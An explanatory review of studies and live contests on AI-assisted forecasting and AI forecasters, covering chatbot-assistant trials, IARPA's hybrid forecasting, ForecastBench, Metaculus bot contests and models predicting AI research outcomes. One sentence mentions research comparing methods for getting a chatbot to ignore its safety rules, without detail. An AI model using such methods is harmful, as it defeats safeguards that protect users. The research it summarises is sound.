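Both halves gained almost exactly the same amount from the assistants. This is weak evidence about whether good forecasters gain less from help, because the test barely predicted who would forecast well. Within the control group, the more skilled half had errors only 0.06 lower than the other half on the main questions, a difference that chance could explain.

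Some members of the control group also rated the questions' difficulty, and they found the migration and Bitcoin questions hardest. The assistants' effect did not differ significantly between these two questions and the other four. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but the migration question was then the only hard one.

The researchers also worried that the assistants might make crowds less accurate. If many people adopt the same chatbot's number, pooling their forecasts no longer cancels out their errors. The researchers took the median forecast on each question as the crowd's forecast and found average errors of 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. The superforecasting assistant did not make the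 crowd less accurate in either analysis, while the biased one made it more accurate with the Bitcoin question included and less accurate without it.

Pooling forecasts also reduced error more than the assistant did. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the average person in the control group had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the average person with the superforecasting assistant and 0.15 for the control group's median forecast. This suggests that an assistant helps someone forecasting alone more than it helps an organisation that can already ask several hundred people.

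### Why the assistants may have helped

The control group also had an AI tool, so the experiment did not compare people who had AI with people who had none. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that AI-assisted forecasts match and may exceed human ones, but showing that would require a group of people working without AI. In principle, the weak chatbot could have made the control group's forecasts worse while the strong one had no effect. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out, though they think it unlikely.

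Giving everyone a chatbot made sense because it helps to even out the effort that people put into the questions. But the control chatbot ran on a weaker model than the others and also refused to forecast. A fourth group, given GPT-4 Turbo with instructions not to forecast, would have separated the effects of these two differences.

The success of the biased assistant is harder to explain. When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo the six questions directly, the superforecasting version was more accurate on all six. On AI papers, the superforecasting version's answer was 55% too low and the biased version's was 322% too high. On flights, their errors were 4% and 46%, respectively. Yet people who used the biased version forecast flights more accurately than anyone else, so they cannot simply have copied its answers.

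Both assistants may have given people a sense of scale. Participants could type any number, and many probably had no idea whether the world has thousands or hundreds of thousands of commercial flights. Even a badly biased answer rules out most wild guesses. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because most of the biased group's advantage came from fewer errors at the upper limit the researchers set. It would also explain why, without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant made the average person more accurate but the median forecast less accurate.

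If the control group were given the latest known value of each quantity and the assistants' advantage disappeared, that would show the assistants had helped mainly by supplying facts. This matters for AI milestones because surveys usually print the current score next to the question, and most benchmark scores must lie between 0% and 100%. Both leave forecasters much less room for wild guesses, so an assistant has less to correct.

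Schoenegger and colleagues favour a different explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people deliberate more. Researchers could test this with an assistant that discusses the evidence but never gives a number, ideally alongside a group that spends the same time on the questions without AI.

A third possibility is that people moved some way towards the assistant's number. To measure this, an experimenter could record each person's forecast before and after the advice, and vary the quality of the advice at random. Such experiments exist for other kinds of decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, review several in which people trusted bad AI advice and rejected good advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. (Their own method has the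 person and the AI judge separately, and combines the judgments afterwards.)

All three explanations could be partly true, and how much each contributes could vary by question. If people mainly adopt the assistant's number, their forecasts should improve as AI forecasters do, but an assistant that only supplies the latest figure is already about as useful as it can be.

### Forecasters shown a statistical model

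The earlier Hybrid Forecasting Competition came closer to isolating the effect of seeing a model's forecast. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran trials in 2018 and 2019 on questions about topics such as oil prices, interest rates and deaths in armed conflicts. Some forecasters saw a chart of past values, while others saw the same chart with an automatic forecast from a statistical model. Both groups had the same background facts, so any difference in accuracy should be due to the forecast.

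The results of the first trial were less clear. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions. Only about a third of the questions had suitable data for a chart, so people in the chart groups often saw nothing extra. The questions without charts provide a useful check. The table gives the volunteers' average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

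| Volunteers' group | Questions with no chart or model | Questions with a chart and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw neither | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Saw charts | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Saw charts and model forecasts | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The group that saw charts beat the first group by 0.05, both on questions that had charts and on questions that had none. The group that saw model forecasts trailed the first group by 0.04 on questions that had a forecast and by 0.07 on questions that had none. Most of these differences must therefore come from something other than seeing a chart or forecast on the question, perhaps from who was in each group. Beger and Ward's regressions indicate that charts helped slightly and model forecasts hurt slightly, but all the factors they considered, including whether the forecaster was a volunteer, explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

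The trial had other problems. Too few volunteers were active, so the organisers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but only to the first and third groups. On questions with a model forecast, the workers who saw it scored 0.38 and those who did not scored 0.39. The models also scored 0.39 on these questions, worse than the 0.28 for volunteers without any aids, so the volunteers had little to learn from them. But even on the ten questions where the models did best, volunteers who saw their forecasts did worse than volunteers without aids.

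*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the second trial, which was larger and better controlled. It randomly divided 547 Mechanical Turk workers into a group that saw past data, a group that also saw model forecasts, and a group that could adjust the models. The workers forecast 398 questions, of which 177 had charts and model forecasts. The groups' mean scores were 0.051, 0.039 and 0.002, on a scale where 0 is about average, each unit is one standard deviation, and lower is better. Seeing or adjusting a model therefore made almost no difference for the average person.

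Seeing model forecasts may have helped good forecasters more. The cutoff score for the best quarter of forecasters was −0.472 in the group with data only and −0.537 in the group that also saw model forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues report that skilled forecasters with access to model forecasts outperformed those who saw only the data. Skill made no difference in the GPT-4 Turbo trial, but that trial measured skill from three quick probabilities. People in the second trial made 134 forecasts each on average, which gives a much better idea of who is skilled.

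The team's best pooled forecast also had a Brier score about 10% lower than the best one from a separate control platform, where people saw neither charts nor models. The team estimated that its pooling method alone would have produced 31% of this advantage, and that adding its own forecasters to the control platform's raised that to 97%. Including the models' forecasts in the pool supplied the last 3%. Some of the added forecasters had seen model forecasts, but adding them also roughly doubled the number of people in the pool, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from AI assistance.

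One reason for the small effects is that people mostly ignored the models. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, treated the forecast *y* of a person who had seen a model's forecast *m* as a mixture of that forecast and the person's own prior view *x*:

$$y = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)m$$

The researchers could not observe people's prior views, so they estimated them from the forecasts of people who had not seen the model's forecast. The average *α* was 0.86, meaning people gave the model a weight of 14%. Someone who would have said 60% and saw a model forecast of 90% would move to about 64%. Even a perfect model forecast would move people only 14% of the way from their prior view to the truth.

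More skilled forecasters gave the models more weight and were better at recognising when the models would help. Less skilled forecasters were more inclined to trust a model that agreed with them. Abeliuk and colleagues note that they cannot tell distrust of the model from confidence in one's own view. A chatbot that explains its reasoning and answers objections might persuade people far more than a line on a chart does, which could make their forecasts better or worse.

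### Three styles of using a chatbot

A more recent study suggests that how people use the AI matters a great deal. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 78 people in Berkeley, California, including 42 students. They worked in 26 teams of three, but each person gave their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other 14 each had one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team answered ten questions drawn at random from a set of 30 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The questions covered economics, international relations and business, and they resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

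Ming watched how the people with AI worked and sorted them into three groups. Automators adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. Validators used the model to check a guess they had already made. Cyborgs went back and forth with the model, exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model handled the data. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

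| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own probabilities | – | 3.5 |

Automators did better than people without AI, Validators did much worse, and only Cyborgs beat the AI working alone. Among people without AI, those with higher scores on reasoning tests made smaller errors (a correlation of about −0.45), as did those with more intellectual humility (−0.66). Among people with AI, reasoning ability was almost unrelated to error. Those who were better at seeing things from another's perspective made smaller errors (−0.32), and the correlations for curiosity and humility were slightly weaker. Ming concludes that the model sets a floor under everyone's performance and that these traits determine who rises above it. The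 Validators' scores contradict the first claim, since they had a model and still did worse than people without one.

The pilot provides no good evidence that access to AI helped on average. Weighting the three styles by size gives an average of 13.6 for people with AI, against 14.7 for those without. Ming's published confidence intervals imply a standard error of almost two points for the first figure, so the difference of 1.1 could easily be chance. Ming also doesn't describe the assignment of teams as random.

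The study also can't show that working like a Cyborg makes people more accurate, because people chose their own style, and the Cyborgs were already more curious, more humble and better at reasoning than the others. Ming accepts that the comparisons between styles are only descriptive. She does not say whether whoever classified people by style knew their scores, which could have influenced the classification.

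The sample is effectively smaller than it looks, because teammates discussed the same questions and used the same model. If their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* people in teams of *m* provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 77 people in the analysis count as about 38. The nine Cyborgs could have come from as few as three teams. The correlation with perspective-taking had a *p*-value of 0.04 before any allowance for teams, and it was one of several traits that Ming tested.

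Some of the numbers are also odd. Automators supposedly adopted the model's answers, yet their errors were nearly twice those of the models. One participant had a negative Brier score, which is impossible, and Ming excluded that person. Scores within the groups varied remarkably little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points among people without AI. If someone gave 80% to ten independent events that each really had an 80% chance, luck alone would make their score vary with a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. Ming acknowledges the low variation but does not explain it.

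Participants could also have looked up the current market probabilities, since the questions were live on Polymarket and the paper describes no step to prevent this. Anyone who copied those probabilities would have scored about 3.5, close to the Cyborgs' 3.8. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will define the styles in advance, try to assign them, and record when each forecast was made relative to the market.

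In a side experiment, another 30 people used a chatbot that asked questions and withheld its answers. Those whom Ming identified as would-be Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that the Automators in the main study benefited more from the model's estimate than from the conversation. But this chatbot also ran on one of the weakest models, and its users rated it 1 or 2 out of 10.

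If the scores are roughly right, they also raise doubts about what people add. Automators and Validators, 33 of the 42 people with AI, did worse on average than the AI alone. Schoenegger and colleagues had anticipated something like this in a comparison with chess, where they say human help improved computers' play for only about ten years, until 2004.

### The missing trial on AI milestones

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that randomised AI help on AI milestone questions, though one may exist elsewhere. The question about AI papers in the 2023 experiment comes closest. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) has more relevant questions, but it compared people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead of giving them its help. Both received the same evidence on 100 AI-related advances, and the people forecast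 more accurately, including on when the advances would happen. This shows only that GPT-4o, now an old model, would not have been an obviously good adviser.

Gains on AI milestones could be smaller than in the 2023 experiment, whose participants were members of the public forecasting unfamiliar quantities only five weeks ahead. People who follow AI closely already know roughly where benchmark scores stand, and the hard part is judging whether a trend will last another year. But gains could also be larger, because current assistants are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo and can search for the latest results. An assistant probably helps people who don't know the current scores, but these experiments provide almost no evidence about whether it helps people who do.

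Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with systematic records of each forecaster's accuracy. If the organiser also randomly chose which forecasters received an AI assistant, such a tournament could serve as the missing trial of AI-assisted forecasting on these milestones.

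## Live contests between AI forecasters and people

If an AI forecaster is as accurate as the best people, anyone can use it to make good forecasts. Several papers have claimed that AI reached this level in backtests, but Metaculus distrusts these results because the models may have already seen the answers. Live contests avoid this problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters had nearly caught up with the best people in these contests, although the organisers don't appear to publish separate scores for questions about AI.

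### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates by filling in templates from Wikipedia and from data series on armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", which come from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves have equal weight in the overall score.

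The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, so newer AI systems have answered different questions. Plain Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment uses the Brier score of the market's own forecast. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from all the forecasters' scores. In its standard form, the model is

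$$b_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij}$$

where *b* is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, *a* depends on the forecaster's accuracy, *d* is the question's difficulty and *e* is chance. Suppose an older AI model scored 0.10 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.15 on a later set. The later set seems harder by 0.05, so a new system that scores 0.13 on it gets an adjusted score of 0.08.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so comparing them depends entirely on models that answered questions in between. Those models may become less accurate over time. Metaculus cites a study in which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Such a decline could make later questions look harder than they are, and newer systems look more accurate than they are. ForecastBench reduces this risk by including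 the current value in each dataset question.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 was the best AI model with 0.101. The median forecast from members of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5 seems to have done well on market questions by copying the market's forecast, which the organisers had included in the prompt. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that forecast.

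### The July 2026 finding

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system came from a company called Cassi AI. A one-sided test of whether that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a small real gap could easily produce the same values.

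AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Superforecasters had held a clear lead on market questions as recently as March, when they scored 80.3 and the nearest AI scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On this scale, guessing scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

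The institute cautioned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and that extrapolating from their scores becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. It planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results by early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update their forecasts in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. They also had many questions to answer in little time, and AI developers have since learned where the dataset questions come from. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out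 a bias in the other direction. ForecastBench compares each AI with the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them.

Good Judgment also complained that the July announcement ignored the copying of market forecasts. *The copier line* compared forecasters' scores on market questions with the score of the market price they had been given. The forecaster did worse than the price in 442 of 527 tests, and none did better by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. (Without that correction, at the usual 5% threshold, forecasters who were only as good as the price would seem to beat it by luck in about 26 of 527 tests.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close, but neither has clearly improved on the publicly available price.

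### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus compares AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on other questions, and combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then scored the two teams against each other:

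$$\text{Bots' score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

Each *p* is the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 72% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
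| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from his *p*-value of 0.935. The professionals outscored the bots in all six seasons, but their lead was clear in only three. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. By summer 2026 the figure was 99.7%, though the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

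The best individual professionals still score higher than the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's most popular contest for people. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130. That rank overstates its performance, because most of the entrants it beat had skipped many questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. A more elaborate system from the start-up Preseen came third overall.

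Bots took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup, the first Cup an AI had won, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, likens Cup results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI forecasts as well as people do.

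### Why the contests give different answers

The human opponents differ between contests. The Cup is open to anyone, and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so a bot can win it in the same summer that four professionals beat every bot in a different contest. A team's median forecast is even harder to beat. ForecastBench also uses a median, but its human forecasters worked separately and two years earlier.

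Scoring rules also affect the results. The Cup gives the most points to forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest, which rewards answering early and updating often, and a bot can do both with little effort. In the contest with professionals, Metaculus scores only the forecast that stands when the question closes.

ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, many of which reward looking up data. For the bot contests, Metaculus's staff also write questions that require a number or a choice among several options. In spring the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and 3.5 on numeric questions. These subsets are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern could be due to chance.

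Much of the apparent disagreement may also be chance. The spring interval implies that the bots' score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. A contest would need about 840 questions for a lead of 1.25 points to be twice its standard error, and the spring contest had 99. A 2027 forecasting contest will let AI systems win prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, but with roughly 35 questions it can only detect a large gap.

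### What a forecasting system adds to a language model

Most AI forecasters run on a commercial language model with a program around it, known as scaffolding. Metaculus's basic bots search for news, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, collect five forecasts from the model and combine them. More elaborate bots run further searches, use several models and check the answer. In autumn 2025 the five best bots using GPT-5 beat a basic GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale for comparing entrants. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is equivalent to around nine months of model progress. This is probably a slight overestimate, because the five best bots were likely also lucky.

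Scaffolding seems to matter more than it used to. The top basic bot ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

The contribution of each part of a forecasting system is hard to measure. In spring, Metaculus ran 11 bots on the same model with different search arrangements. The bot using a news service called AskNews scored higher on average than the one that did no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. In a live test of another system, the AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. More reasoning before answering also seems to help. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won every time. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, or somewhat higher if the pairs' results depended on each other.

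Averaging bots' forecasts improves accuracy up to a point. In the spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

Recalibration corrects forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past forecasts and outcomes, then converts each new forecast *p* into *p*′:

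$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *a* is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% when *b* is 1.5 and 60% when *b* is 0.5. Besides the gain of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, Metaculus found an improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score on multiple-choice questions.

Some builders also stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, a bot that forecasts 99% scores about 4 points more than one that forecasts 95% if the event happens, and about 161 points less if it doesn't. The 99% forecast therefore scores better on average only if such events happen more than 39 times out of 40. In the autumn 2025 survey of prize-winning builders, 47% of the top 15 used a limit, compared with 29% of the lower half.

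Surveys like this can't show what caused a bot to do well. In spring, Metaculus tested 33 features of bots, and none had a statistically significant link with performance after correcting for the number of tests. *Programming Prescience*, a study based on interviews with 15 prize-winning builders, found that they frequently added complexity that didn't help. Simple mistakes can also outweigh clever design. One builder's bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused the units.

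### How much of this concerns AI milestones

Artificial intelligence is one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring contest, but the published results break down scores by question type, not subject. Two questions Metaculus gives as examples were whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk. Both concern AI companies rather than AI capabilities. ForecastBench also breaks down its results only by question type. Its market questions may include some on AI, but the sources of its dataset questions suggest that few of those are about AI.

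Separate scores for the AI questions might not be very informative anyway. If the 99 spring questions were spread evenly over the 17 categories, about six would be about AI. If scores on those six varied as much as scores did over the whole contest, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 19 points either side of the average, and 19 points is nearly as large as the bots' worst deficit.

Milestone forecasts can also differ in form from contest questions. They often look years ahead, while the Cup lasts four months. Some are conditional, such as a forecast of when AI would reach a given score if companies slowed their spending. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions about a year earlier.

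### When would AI match superforecasters?

Matching top human forecasters in these contests is itself an AI milestone, and people have tried to predict when it will happen. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores on ForecastBench to estimate when AI would match superforecasters there. They noted that the writer Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two.

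GPT-4.5 trailed by 0.020 Brier points, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 1.25 years. It would close in May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or in January 2027 if counted from October 2025. The fitted line gave November 2026.

Other forecasters considered when AI would *beat* people, which is harder. LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports their median forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected when AI would surpass the pooled forecast of its users and then that of its professionals.

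| Forecast | Predicted date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Match superforecasters on dataset questions | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Match superforecasters on market questions | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Match superforecasters overall | November 2026 (95% interval: December 2025 to January 2028) | Likely by July 2026 |
| Beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to LEAP | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) | Not established |
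| Beat Metaculus's users | April 2026 | Close in May 2026 |
| Beat Metaculus's professionals | Mid-2027 | Professionals narrowly ahead in summer 2026 |

Bastani and colleagues' straight-line extrapolation did well, partly by luck. It was based on models with basic prompts and no access to news, and they warned that more elaborate systems would probably do better. Cassi's system, which searches for evidence and combines several models, then probably reached parity four months before the predicted date.

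The July result doesn't show that the LEAP forecasts were wrong. One superforecaster on the panel called beating the median a much higher bar than being competitive. Another respondent pointed out that an AI would eventually score better by chance, since new ones enter every two weeks. The date of the milestone therefore depends on whether any higher score counts or only a statistically clear lead. If AI takes a clear lead in 2027, all three groups will have predicted the milestone too late, as broad panels have often done with benchmarks. Unusually, superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than experts did.

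### People who already use AI

Some of the people in these contests may have used AI to make their forecasts. Metaculus notes that its professionals use language models, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional who helps him improve his predictions. The published results don't separate people who used AI from those who didn't. If the professionals relied on it heavily, the near-tie in 2026 suggests that their own judgment added little to what the bots could do alone. Combining people and AI looks more promising if the professionals barely used it, because the two would then have reached similar accuracy in different ways.

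Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. It uses AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports, but always involves people in forecasts for clients. Its main example is the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate cut in September 2025. Superforecasters were certain it would happen, the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent), and an AI system went below 90% before rising closer to the other forecasts. The AI's written reasons relied on market forecasts, so Good Judgment thinks people are needed to notice when the market is wrong. The example is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast for an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

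Metaculus's scores allow a rough estimate of what simple averaging would achieve. If *d* is the logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals', the average of the two probabilities beats the professionals' forecast by approximately

$$100\left(\frac{d}{2}+\frac{d^2}{8}\right)$$

points. The first term is half the bots' score, and the second is a bonus that grows with the disagreement between the teams. For spring 2026, the first term averages −0.6 and the second about 0.4, so the pooled forecast would have scored 0.2 points below the professionals, almost a tie. In summer the teams' forecasts seem to have differed more. If that contest also had about 100 questions, the pooled forecast would have been about one point ahead of both teams. Metaculus could check this exactly, since it has both teams' forecasts for every question.

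## Tests of AI forecasts about AI research and progress

AI forecasters that nearly match the best human forecasters on elections and share prices may still be poor at forecasting AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on AI. He says top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

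Four studies have tested language models on predictions about AI research. The strongest models were often good at judging which method would work, but their forecasts of scores and dates were much less reliable. None of the studies used the specialised systems that lead the live contests, so the studies give only indirect evidence on whether general forecasting skill carries over to forecasts about AI.

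### Choosing the better of two ideas

Picking the better of two research ideas is the task least like a milestone forecast. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers, with both methods in a pair taken from the same paper so that their results were comparable.

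OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right. After the researchers trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs, it got 77% right. When they trained it on its own written reasoning instead, it got about 48% right, so the gain came from training on many outcomes.

To limit leakage, every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, which the researchers give as GPT-4.1's training cutoff. The system's search tool returned only papers from before that date. The trained system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas. The system was about as accurate when the older method had won, which suggests it wasn't just picking the newer one. That shortcut would often work because researchers tend to publish methods that beat older ones.

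The 51.9% score may reflect some skill, even though it looks like guessing. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the model changed its answer. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts on language models, who answered in groups of five. On 45 pairs, the experts' majority vote was right 22 times (48.9%) and the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%). If the experts' and the system's errors were independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact gives 27 right answers, two fewer than the system.

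The result is encouraging for AI forecasters in general but less so for forecasting AI milestones. GPT-4.1 learned from thousands of resolved examples, while tournaments and surveys on milestones have produced perhaps a few hundred, many of them correlated.

### Predicting the size of an improvement

Forecasters need to know how much scores will rise, as well as which method is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models predict changes in score. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to machine-learning programs for eight old contests on Kaggle, a competition site. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models were then given each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

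The researchers ran the experiments themselves, so the exact results could not have been in any model's training data. That data may still have included information about which methods tend to win these contests. The study compares models with one another but not with people.

The table covers the 269 changes with usable results. *R*² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. The slope is how much the predicted change rises for each unit of actual change. The last column, calculated from *R*² and the slope, is how much the actual change rises for each unit of predicted change.

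| Model | Right direction | *R*² | Slope | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Even the best model, Opus 5.5, varied widely in accuracy between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 on a task about detecting abusive comments and 0.39 on one about identifying dog breeds. More reasoning helped the three strongest models. For example, Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

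Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of two standard deviations went with a predicted change of only about 1.2. But any honest forecaster with incomplete knowledge would show this pattern. Such a forecaster predicts the average outcome given what it knows, and the largest outcomes are partly due to things it could not have known. If *b* is the slope in the table, then

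$$\text{actual change per unit of predicted change} = \frac{R^2}{b}$$

and for a well-calibrated forecaster this equals 1. All five models are below 1, so their predictions were, if anything, too bold. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged only about 0.8.

Similarly, a list of AI's most impressive advances will consist mostly of things forecasters underestimated, even if their forecasts were unbiased. To show a bias, someone has to choose the questions before knowing the answers.

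### Predicting a benchmark score

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) come closer to a milestone forecast in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* by asking models to predict a score. They collected 2,290 published results for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. From each paper, they described the benchmark and test conditions, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. Other models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

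The best of them, GPT-5, had an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025. Predicting the average score for every benchmark would have given an error of 23 points. GPT-5's error on results from 2023 and 2024 was almost the same, at 14.7 points, which suggests that it wasn't just reproducing published scores. The researchers also checked 60 descriptions and found none that revealed the score.

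GPT-5 was better at ranking scores than at predicting their exact values. When two tests differed only in which part of a benchmark they used, it usually predicted which part would have the higher score, especially if the gap was large.

In a small comparison, seven PhD students made 20 predictions each. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the average-score rule. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions.

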